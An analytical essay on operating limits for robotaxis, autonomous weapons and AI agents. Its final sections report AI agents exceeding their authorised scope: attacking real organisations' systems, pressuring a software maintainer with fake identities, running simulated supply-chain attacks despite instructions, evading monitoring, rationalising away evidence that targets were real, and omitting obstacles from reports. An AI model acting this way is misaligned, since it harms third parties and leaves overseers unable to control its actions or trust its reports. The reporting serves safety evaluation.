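A robotaxi can't be assumed to harm nobody just because it has stopped. Staying still is usually the better default after a collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the American car safety regulator's letter about the recall, warns that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. But stopping is much less clearly right when hundreds of cars do it at once.

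### Stopping during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights and mobile networks failed. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, report that the cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, but it is unclear how many stalled.

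Each car stopped for a sensible reason. When it is unclear how a Waymo should proceed, the car can send remote staff a "confirmation check". Waymo said the power cut produced a backlog of these requests (Hoodline, 2025).

A rough calculation shows how such a backlog can arise. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs 30 seconds per request and each vehicle sends one request an hour. The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute while only 50 arrive, so they keep up easily.

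Suppose that 500 cars are in an area where the traffic lights are out, and that each drives for a minute before it has to ask an agent again. Even if the agents ignore every other city, they can release only 140 cars a minute, so at any moment about 140 cars are moving and 360 are stationary. Each car is stopped for over two and a half minutes at every junction where it asks, so the cars can block the streets even when they are all working properly.

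Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo paused service that evening, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The company told Fortune that most active trips finished before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. It also announced software updates to prevent a repeat.

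A moral ODD could have helped here, but it would have needed a condition on the whole fleet. For example, Waymo could stop sending cars into an area once requests from there have waited longer than 30 seconds. No single car can detect that backlog, just as no single hiring decision reveals a ratio of pass rates. The condition also has to take effect while there are still enough agents to get the remaining cars off the road.

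Suspending the service also harms people, since some need a taxi most urgently when the power is out. But a stalled robotaxi doesn't help them either. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of stalled cars on the streets after an earthquake, flood or fire. In such emergencies, clearing the streets seems more important than continuing to take bookings.

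### A wrong answer about a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. By December 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 20 cases that school year in which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped bus, according to Community Impact (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it had found a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then continue. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, but the district reported five more cases that month after the update. On 10 December, Waymo notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The total still rose to 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

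The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose penalties, examined one of these cases. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

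The transfer of control itself, of the kind a VODD specifies in its exit conditions, went smoothly. The car stopped in time and sent its question to a person, who answered. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it issued its preliminary report.

The agent answered a factual question, and nobody had to consider whether passing was worth the risk. Waiting might delay an empty car by a minute, while passing could kill a child. If a wrong pass is a thousand times as bad as a needless wait, the car should continue only when the probability that the signals are off is above 99.9%. If one in a hundred "no" answers is wrong, a single answer does not meet that threshold. A second agent would help only if the two tended to make different mistakes. It might be safer for the car to wait while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies.

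On 20 November, the school district had asked for a different limit, under which Waymo would stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This limit would suit a moral ODD well, because its purpose is to keep children safe and it can be checked with a clock. It would have kept the car off the road at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

However, the two periods total 8 hours and 10 minutes, about a third of the day, and a ban during those hours would also cover streets that no school bus uses. Waymo could instead avoid only streets on bus routes, but the condition would then depend on buses running on time.

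A ban might also replace robotaxis with worse drivers. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. On 12 January, one robotaxi and five human-driven vehicles passed the bus. The district's total of 24 isn't enough to test Waymo's claim, which would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and how often they pass it.

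Still, the district had good reason to ask for a temporary halt while Waymo tried to fix the problem. A software fault can affect the whole fleet, unlike one human driver's bad habit, and two attempted fixes had not ended the violations. The NTSB is investigating a further case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

### Whether a person can take over in time

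Exponent used earlier research on human drivers to judge whether a person could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in San Francisco. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Braking to a stop from the Cruise car's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

| Decision | Time available | Time a person needs |
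|---|---|---|
| Stop the car after the Nissan hits the pedestrian | 2.9 seconds | 3.1 to 4.2 seconds |
| Stop the car after she lands in its lane | 0.78 seconds | 2.2 to 2.8 seconds |
| Prevent the car from moving again | 0.05 seconds | Up to 5 seconds for remote staff to connect, plus time to understand the scene |

The response times in the first two rows are for people who are already driving. Someone who has been reading while the software drove must also look up, take the wheel and work out what is happening. A Level 3 system is supposed to give a driver at least several seconds for this, which is longer than the interval between the two collisions. Shared steering helped drivers react faster in George and colleagues' simulator study, but drivers who have to keep steering lose much of the benefit of automation.

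The Cruise car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with the two colliding 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. A safety driver who recognised the danger then could have stopped in time, even with a 3-second response. The car would not have asked anyone for help at that point, because its software didn't account for possible collisions between other road users. Koopman thinks Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early.

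Cruise's own design created the shortage of time in the third row. The car could have waited after it stopped, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact. They saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in a slightly delayed video and could hear the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it holds up traffic.

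It is hard to say how long such a wait would last, because companies publish little about their remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to Markey's office (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that network delays varied between companies, suggesting that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe.

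Waymo's connection delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and its interactions "typically last only seconds", according to The Verge's description of its letter to Markey. A car at 25 mph travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. These delays are short enough for advising a stationary car, but they don't include the time an agent needs to become free, understand the situation and decide. During the power cut, the wait for a free agent could have been much longer than the network delay.

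Remote staff also differ in what they can do. Waymo's agents in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines advise the car but do not drive it. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote operators drive its cars directly, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026). Direct driving lets a person rescue a car that can't follow advice, but it makes network delay matter much more, because the delay affects every steering correction. German law avoids this problem because the technical supervisor doesn't steer.

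Remote staff can also help people outside the car, if they know this is part of their job. Cruise's contractors knew almost immediately that the car had hit someone, but Koopman found no indication that they or Cruise contacted emergency services. A bystander's call alerted emergency services two minutes after the collision. Cruise first classified the accident as minor, and its crisis team did not receive a clear message about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning.

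The response was better after a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked and hit a student in Santa Monica. The student fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The car may have obstructed traffic until then, but that seems a minor drawback when stopping gives a person time to check whether anyone is underneath.

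## Autonomous weapons: limits on target, place and time

Unlike a robotaxi, some weapons cannot stop or ask a person for guidance after launch, so their users have to set every limit beforehand. States have argued about such limits for more than a decade. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013.

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a human approving each strike. It doesn't have to use AI. The person who activates it may not know which target it will hit, or exactly when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A remotely operated drone isn't autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the target and decides when and where to strike.

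### What the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended since 2021 that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those with unpredictable effects and those that target people. It would allow others within limits:

- *Targets*: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars.
- *Duration, area and scale*: how long the weapon may operate, where, and how many attacks it may make.
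- *Situations*: for instance, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- *Supervision*: people must be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Apart from supervision, these could be entries in an ODD. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the limit on targets with the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are on board, but it could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status. The limit therefore makes the weapon less dependent on facts that can change after launch.

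The ICRC wants to ban using autonomous weapons to target people because it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which this would not risk breaking the law. The weapon might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law also protects.

### What states have agreed

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), resembles the ICRC's list. Under it, states would limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. The weapon should also not significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission. The text sets no numerical limits,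 so armies could choose very different durations, such as ten minutes or ten days.

The experts changed the text again before adopting their report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer refers to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, because Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The states had already left the ICRC's ban on targeting people out of the July draft and removed the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

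The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel objected to the proposed approach. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

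Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid attacks expected to cause disproportionate civilian harm. Russia considers this law sufficient. It told a preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

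### A domain for one gun

Suppose an army uses an automatic gun to protect an ammunition depot from attack drones. Once an officer arms the gun, it fires without further human approval. The following domain illustrates this case with invented figures.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Uncrewed aircraft that match a listed attack drone in size, speed and engine noise | Radar and microphones |
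| Area | Targets within 2 km of the depot, with no firing towards the village to the east | Radar and a map |
| Time | Up to 6 hours after an officer arms the gun | Clock |
| Scale | 10 engagements, after which an officer must arm it again | Counter |
| Civilians | Nobody in the fields where shells and debris may fall | Patrols beforehand, then cameras |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage | An officer's judgement |

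The army has a practical reason not to require approval for each shot. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 2 kilometres in 40 seconds, which may give an officer enough time to check it. If ten arrive together, the officer has 4 seconds for each.

A clock and a counter can check the limits on time and scale almost perfectly, and the limit on area works like a geofence. Recognising the type of target is harder, but engineers can test how often the gun confuses an attack drone with a small crewed aircraft, then decide whether that error rate is low enough.

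The row on civilians can be checked only because it excludes everybody, not just civilians. A camera can detect a person in a field, but it can't reliably show whether that person is a civilian. Even someone with a rifle may be a farmer. If the army wanted to allow firing over fields with enemy soldiers in them, it would need a way to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which the present rule makes unnecessary.

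This gun also avoids the problem of surrender, because its targets have nobody on board. Restricting a weapon to military objects doesn't always avoid that problem. A tank's crew may want to surrender, and a weapon that recognises tanks by radar and engine noise would attack them anyway. The ICRC's proposed ban probably wouldn't cover such a weapon, since the weapon's target profile describes a vehicle.

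No sensor measures proportionality. Proportionality depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning the battle, as the philosopher Seumas Miller points out in an article on meaningful human control and collective responsibility for these weapons (Miller, 2025). If the army empties the depot at noon, protecting it is worth much less, and a risk to people nearby that was acceptable in the morning may now be excessive, even though the gun's sensors would detect no difference.

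Leaving the domain can also lead to deaths. If the gun switches itself off after six hours while drones are approaching, the soldiers at the depot lose their protection. The gun should warn the officer well before the time runs out, so that somebody can reassess the situation and arm it again.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to put some of these judgements into software. In 2009, he and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor, an early form of runtime enforcement, sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It allowed an attack only if at least one rule required it and no rule prohibited it. If an attack passed this test, the governor searched for a weapon and firing position that would keep civilian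 harm acceptably low.

The researchers tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the site. This showed that software could apply such a rule when it had the right information, but not that real sensors could tell a fighter from a mourner or that anyone could calculate military advantage during a battle.

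Miller doubts that better engineering will close this gap. He argues that moral properties such as innocence can't be reduced to physical ones, so a machine can only follow non-moral proxies. His example is a rule to shoot only at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. A soldier in light blue who is trying to surrender could match that description until he drops his weapon.

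### The case for limits set beforehand

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, doesn't expect weapons to make moral judgements. He argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. He calls such weapons *off-the-loop*. A person can override an *on-the-loop* weapon throughout the mission.

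Wood starts from weapons that armies already use. A soldier who fires a long-range artillery shell or a fire-and-forget missile can't call it back, yet few people would conclude that the soldier has no control over it. Some anti-missile systems also work without a human approving or supervising each shot. Some campaigners have demanded direct human control over every individual attack, a requirement Wood calls a ban in disguise. If meaningful control required that, these existing weapons would fail the test too.

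He then describes how the people who deploy a weapon can narrow down what it might do:

1. *Hardware.* A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade can't bring down a large building.
2. *Place and time.* The deployers choose an area and a period in which they expect few civilians.
3. *Targeting parameters.* They choose which sensors must agree, how confident the software must be, and which markings rule out an attack.

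Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Say it attacks 19 out of 20 tanks and half of the bulldozers it encounters. By day, with 20 tanks and 20 bulldozers in the area, it would attack 19 tanks and 10 bulldozers, so about 34% of its strikes would hit bulldozers. At night, with the same tanks but only 2 bulldozers, the share would fall to 5%. Its deployers can make the same weapon much less dangerous to civilians by choosing when to use it, but they still have to decide whether 5% is acceptable.

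Wood calls a weapon *will-extending* when its deployers understand it well enough to foresee and limit its effects. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can do so, the strikes carry out the soldier's decision. This remains true even if the weapon hits a bulldozer, provided the soldier knew that it might. The soldier controlled the weapon, though not the outcome, and is responsible for having taken the risk.

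Wood contrasts this with *will-offloading* systems, in which a person defers to a machine's judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst formally makes every decision, but may come to trust the software more than their own judgement and approve whatever it suggests. The analyst may then exercise less control than the soldier who planned a mission carefully before releasing the weapon.

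Diplomats have had a similar argument. In 2025 the chair of the UN expert group asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In September 2026 Turkey's delegate said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript.

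Wood's argument is convincing about responsibility. The person who chose the grid square, the hour and the sensors can't blame the machine, which satisfies much of the tracing condition. But Wood accepts that someone can control a weapon, in his sense, and still make a terrible decision. On his account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls it and is using it criminally. He also assumes that deployers act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn during a mission, and allows that other moral or legal principles may forbid an off-the-loop weapon that is under control.

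### When circumstances change after launch

Miller concludes that states should prohibit off-the-loop weapons (he calls them "out-of-the-loop"), but that some on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions. He worries about a weapon mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one when no human can intervene. He thinks the contexts in which soldiers apply principles such as proportionality can't be precisely defined. If so, nobody can write all the relevant limits into a weapon beforehand.

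Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, arguing that autonomous weapons can't track the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood replies that the law has never required a weapon to respond to reasons. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor is ill and needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it and is at fault for forgetting the visitor.

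Wood points out that changed circumstances affect every weapon, since a civilian can step into the path of a bullet after it is fired. But the risk depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the target area once every ten hours on average. The chance that one arrives during an artillery shell's 30-second flight is about 1 in 1,200. If a weapon searches the area for an hour, the chance is nearly 10%. Wood accepts that precautions must increase as the delay grows, and he wants narrow limits on time and place. His comparison with bullets and shells therefore supports short missions much better than long ones.

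Miller also accepts that control is a matter of degree. The factors he considers relevant include a small payload, a short range, good sensor data and the absence of civilians, as in trench warfare after all civilians have left. Wood would set nearly the same parameters, but the two disagree about whether a person must be able to stop the weapon.

A supervisor can't assess ten drones in 40 seconds, and one who tried might approve every target the gun selected, the kind of deference Wood criticises. But the supervisor could stop the gun when a rescue helicopter's crew radios that they will arrive in five minutes, or when the army empties the depot. Supervision is most useful here for noticing that the assumptions behind the domain no longer hold, which can usually be done more slowly than checking each target.

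Supervision also depends on a working connection, and enemies jam radio signals. An on-the-loop weapon that loses contact becomes an off-the-loop weapon unless it stops by itself. Stopping would be consistent with Miller's prohibition, but the enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming it. The December 2025 text leaves open whether a weapon that loses contact must stop. Under that text, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A timer set before launch could meet the second alternative, even if nobody could call the weapon off.

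An officer a few hundred metres away can control the gun at the depot by cable, so there is little reason to give up the ability to intervene. The case for prohibition is strongest for a weapon that searches a large area for hours without contact with its operator. Limits set beforehand work when the facts behind them are unlikely to change before the mission ends. That can be true of a ten-minute mission against tanks in open desert, but it is rarely true on a road that civilians use.

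### Limits in a supplier's contract

Companies can also try to limit military use through their contracts. The AI developer Anthropic had barred the US Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and courts reached differing interim decisions that spring.

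Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough, so better models could remove that objection. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain, just as inferring employees' emotions would be no less intrusive with more accurate software.

Operating limits set by contract are also hard to enforce. A supplier may not be able to see how an army uses a model on a classified network, and if it discovers a violation, its main remedy is to withdraw the product. The customer can then turn to another supplier. Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement also contained limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the dispute did not end such clauses, but it showed that a government can punish a supplier for insisting on them.

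## General-purpose models and agents: limits of use and authorised scope

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department ruled out two uses of models that can do thousands of other things. A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is not built for any single task. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it take many steps, such as browsing the web, running programs and sending messages, without a person approving each one. The army could write the depot gun's domain in six rows because it knew what the gun was for, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next user will ask for a birthday poem or a diagnosis.

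### An ODD for AI systems in general

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessing the risks of a general-purpose model requires first defining where people will use it. Auditors mostly test general properties of a model, such as its accuracy. Each possible use has its own risks, and there are too many uses to examine. Khlaaf therefore proposes an ODD for AI systems and a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

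Her ODD has five categories:

- *Application* is the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- *Users and agents* are the people involved, including those who appear in the data and those who check the output.
- *Vector* is the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface.
- *Protected characteristics* include race, age and disability.
- *Assets* are what an organisation could lose, such as data or money.

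Assessors choose an application and look for hazards in each combination of the other categories. Counting only the main entries, the five lists allow 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations. Fixing the application leaves 6,384, many of which will be irrelevant to a given system. One of Khlaaf's examples is software for classifying skin cancer that was trained on too few patients with darker skin. By considering health, training data and race together, assessors identify the hazard that the software may miss a cancer. They rate the hazard's severity and likelihood, choose a remedy, and then rate the hazard again.

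This is more a checklist for finding hazards than a boundary. Race and money are things at stake, not conditions that a system can be inside or outside, and the categories come with no permitted values, monitor or fallback. There is also no separate category for actions, perhaps because the models Khlaaf had in mind in March 2023, such as GPT-3, mainly produced text. She leaves open how to estimate likelihoods, so fixing the domain makes the list of hazards manageable but doesn't make the risks measurable. The paper was published by the security company Trail of Bits. A week later, *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced the company's AI risk assessment service, so the company had a commercial interest in finding existing assessments inadequate.

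Khlaaf separates safety from *value alignment*, the aim of making an AI system's goals match human values. She treats alignment as a requirement, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, while safety concerns the harm the system may cause even when it does that. In her driving example, the requirement is that a car get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane line if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Values are therefore an optional part of her ODD, whereas the Delft group put moral reasons at the centre of theirs. The two approaches are closer in practice, because Khlaaf counts discrimination as a harm.

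Khlaaf is also wary of the *human in the loop*, a person who takes part in the system's work, for instance by correcting its output. Developers can use this person to shift accountability and avoid other safety measures. She wants assessors to specify the person's role, and borrows a list of nine, including correcting errors, being accountable, and adding friction. For example, a recruiter who is supposed to correct the bank's hiring software needs time to read the transcripts, while one who is there only to be accountable may just sign.

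In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) apply the ODD earlier, when developers design a system. Their two main steps before designing the model are defining the domain and checking data quality, because the results determine which safeguards the model needs. The domain includes the task, the data sources, the location with its laws and culture, and technical constraints such as memory. They deal with ethical requirements separately. Unlike Khlaaf, they describe what the system should do at the limits of its domain. It should recognise inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, and either warn the user or decline to answer. If monitoring after release reveals a problem, the developers adjust the domain.

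This would help with a credit model that receives an income far above any in its training data. It would not detect a request for a fraudulent email, because a general-purpose model's training data probably contains many such emails. The request is morally objectionable even though it is well within the model's abilities.

### The limits that developers use

Developers of general-purpose models don't usually publish an ODD. They combine several other kinds of limit:

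- A *usage policy* is a list of forbidden uses in the terms that customers accept. The developer can close the account of anyone who violates it.
- A *behavioural specification* describes how the model should respond, and the developer trains the model to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known examples.
- A *classifier* is separate software that screens requests or answers and can block the dangerous ones.
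- The *authorised scope* is what an operator, meaning the person or company running an agent, allows it to do in a particular task.

The intended purpose in EU law, discussed earlier, also limits use. OpenAI concluded that safeguards for models with advanced hacking skills have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. A usage policy addresses only malicious users, because the threat of losing an account doesn't apply to a model.

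In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the behaviour the company trained and tested for, including conditions on the user, purpose, action and context.

| Condition on | Examples from OpenAI | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk, and age-appropriate limits for under-18s | The flag on the account. Age is harder, because users can lie about it |
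| Purpose | Safe handling of requests to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud | An openly stated purpose, but not a concealed one |
| Action | No unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access or evasion of controls | Whether a payment or deletion has the required permission |
| Context | Caution when the danger comes from the wider situation and not from an explicit request | Only what appears in the conversation and files |

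The conditions on actions are the easiest to enforce from outside the model. A bank's software can refuse every payment above £100 without knowing what the payment is for. Conditions on purpose are much harder to enforce. A bank and a fraudster may make identical requests for a message asking a customer to confirm a payment, so a classifier that blocked the fraudster's request would also block the bank's.

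The operator has to write many of the limits on what an agent may do. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's suggested instructions for long tasks with a later version of the model. Under these instructions, the agent should make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop and ask if the scope changes substantially, it is blocked, or it needs a decision from the user, and it should check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

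Suppose a travel company asks an agent to copy its customer records into a new database. The agent finds duplicates and merges them in the new copy. The merge is reversible because the old database still exists, so the agent can continue and report what it did. It would have to ask before deleting the old database, or before opening the marketing department's files, even if those files were the only way to fill in thousands of missing addresses.

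These instructions resemble the exit conditions of a VODD, which also specify when the vehicle has to ask someone a question. But the highway example used figures, such as 20% extra travel time, while the agent has to judge what counts as a substantial change of scope. The company can replace some of that judgement with a technical limit. If it gives the agent read-only access to the old database, the agent can't delete the records, however it interprets the instructions.

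### How well agents keep to their scope

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it ran agents through a security challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven different models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

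Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 left its scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are rough at best because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it does to measure a model's capabilities. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the intended solution was available. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and it had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

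That last condition recalls the choice between permissive and restrictive ODDs. The instructions didn't mention deceiving strangers, and the agents behaved as if anything unmentioned was allowed. AISI had relied on the models' training to cover what the instructions left out.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so the test could not affect real people or systems. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack outside its scope, while GPT-5.6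 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

AISI then changed the prompt to explicitly confine the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still attacked simulated internet targets occasionally, though the word "occasionally" suggests that the clear boundary helped. The main uncertainty is whether Astra noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

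OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. In its own tests, Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The two organisations' results could both be correct, because an attack is rarely a useful shortcut in ordinary programming, while AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents in which a model had used one that way. The travel company should probably give more weight to OpenAI's figures, and anyone running security tests with the safeguards off should give more weight to AISI's.

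However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and it also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitors missed misbehaviour, although OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions.

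In late September OpenAI announced that it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The statement included no failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The decision shows that a developer can make staying within scope a condition for release, even at a commercial cost.

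OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This matters for scope because an operator who reads only the final report may never learn that the agent met a barrier and found a way around it.

In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest simulated network attack in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that were not cut short. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol never completed it. The internet was switched off and the attack was the assigned task, so the runs measured the models' ability rather than whether they would stay within an authorised scope. But an agent with this ability can now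 do more damage if it exceeds its scope.

### A boundary that the agent interprets

An agent has to interpret limits given in words, often when those limits block a solution, so its goal can influence how it interprets them. A car's software has less room for this problem because it compares measurements, such as how heavy the rain is, with limits that engineers have set, and the measurements don't depend on whether the car has a reason to continue.

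*AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three cases that Anthropic found in a review of 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. The prompts said that the agents had no internet access, but an error in the test environment gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. At first the agents could reasonably assume that these systems were part of the exercise. Once there were signs that the targets were real, the three models responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

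All three had evidence that they were outside their domain, so better sensors would not have helped Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 detected that it was outside its domain but continued anyway, while Mythos 5 did not detect this because it explained away a correct observation.

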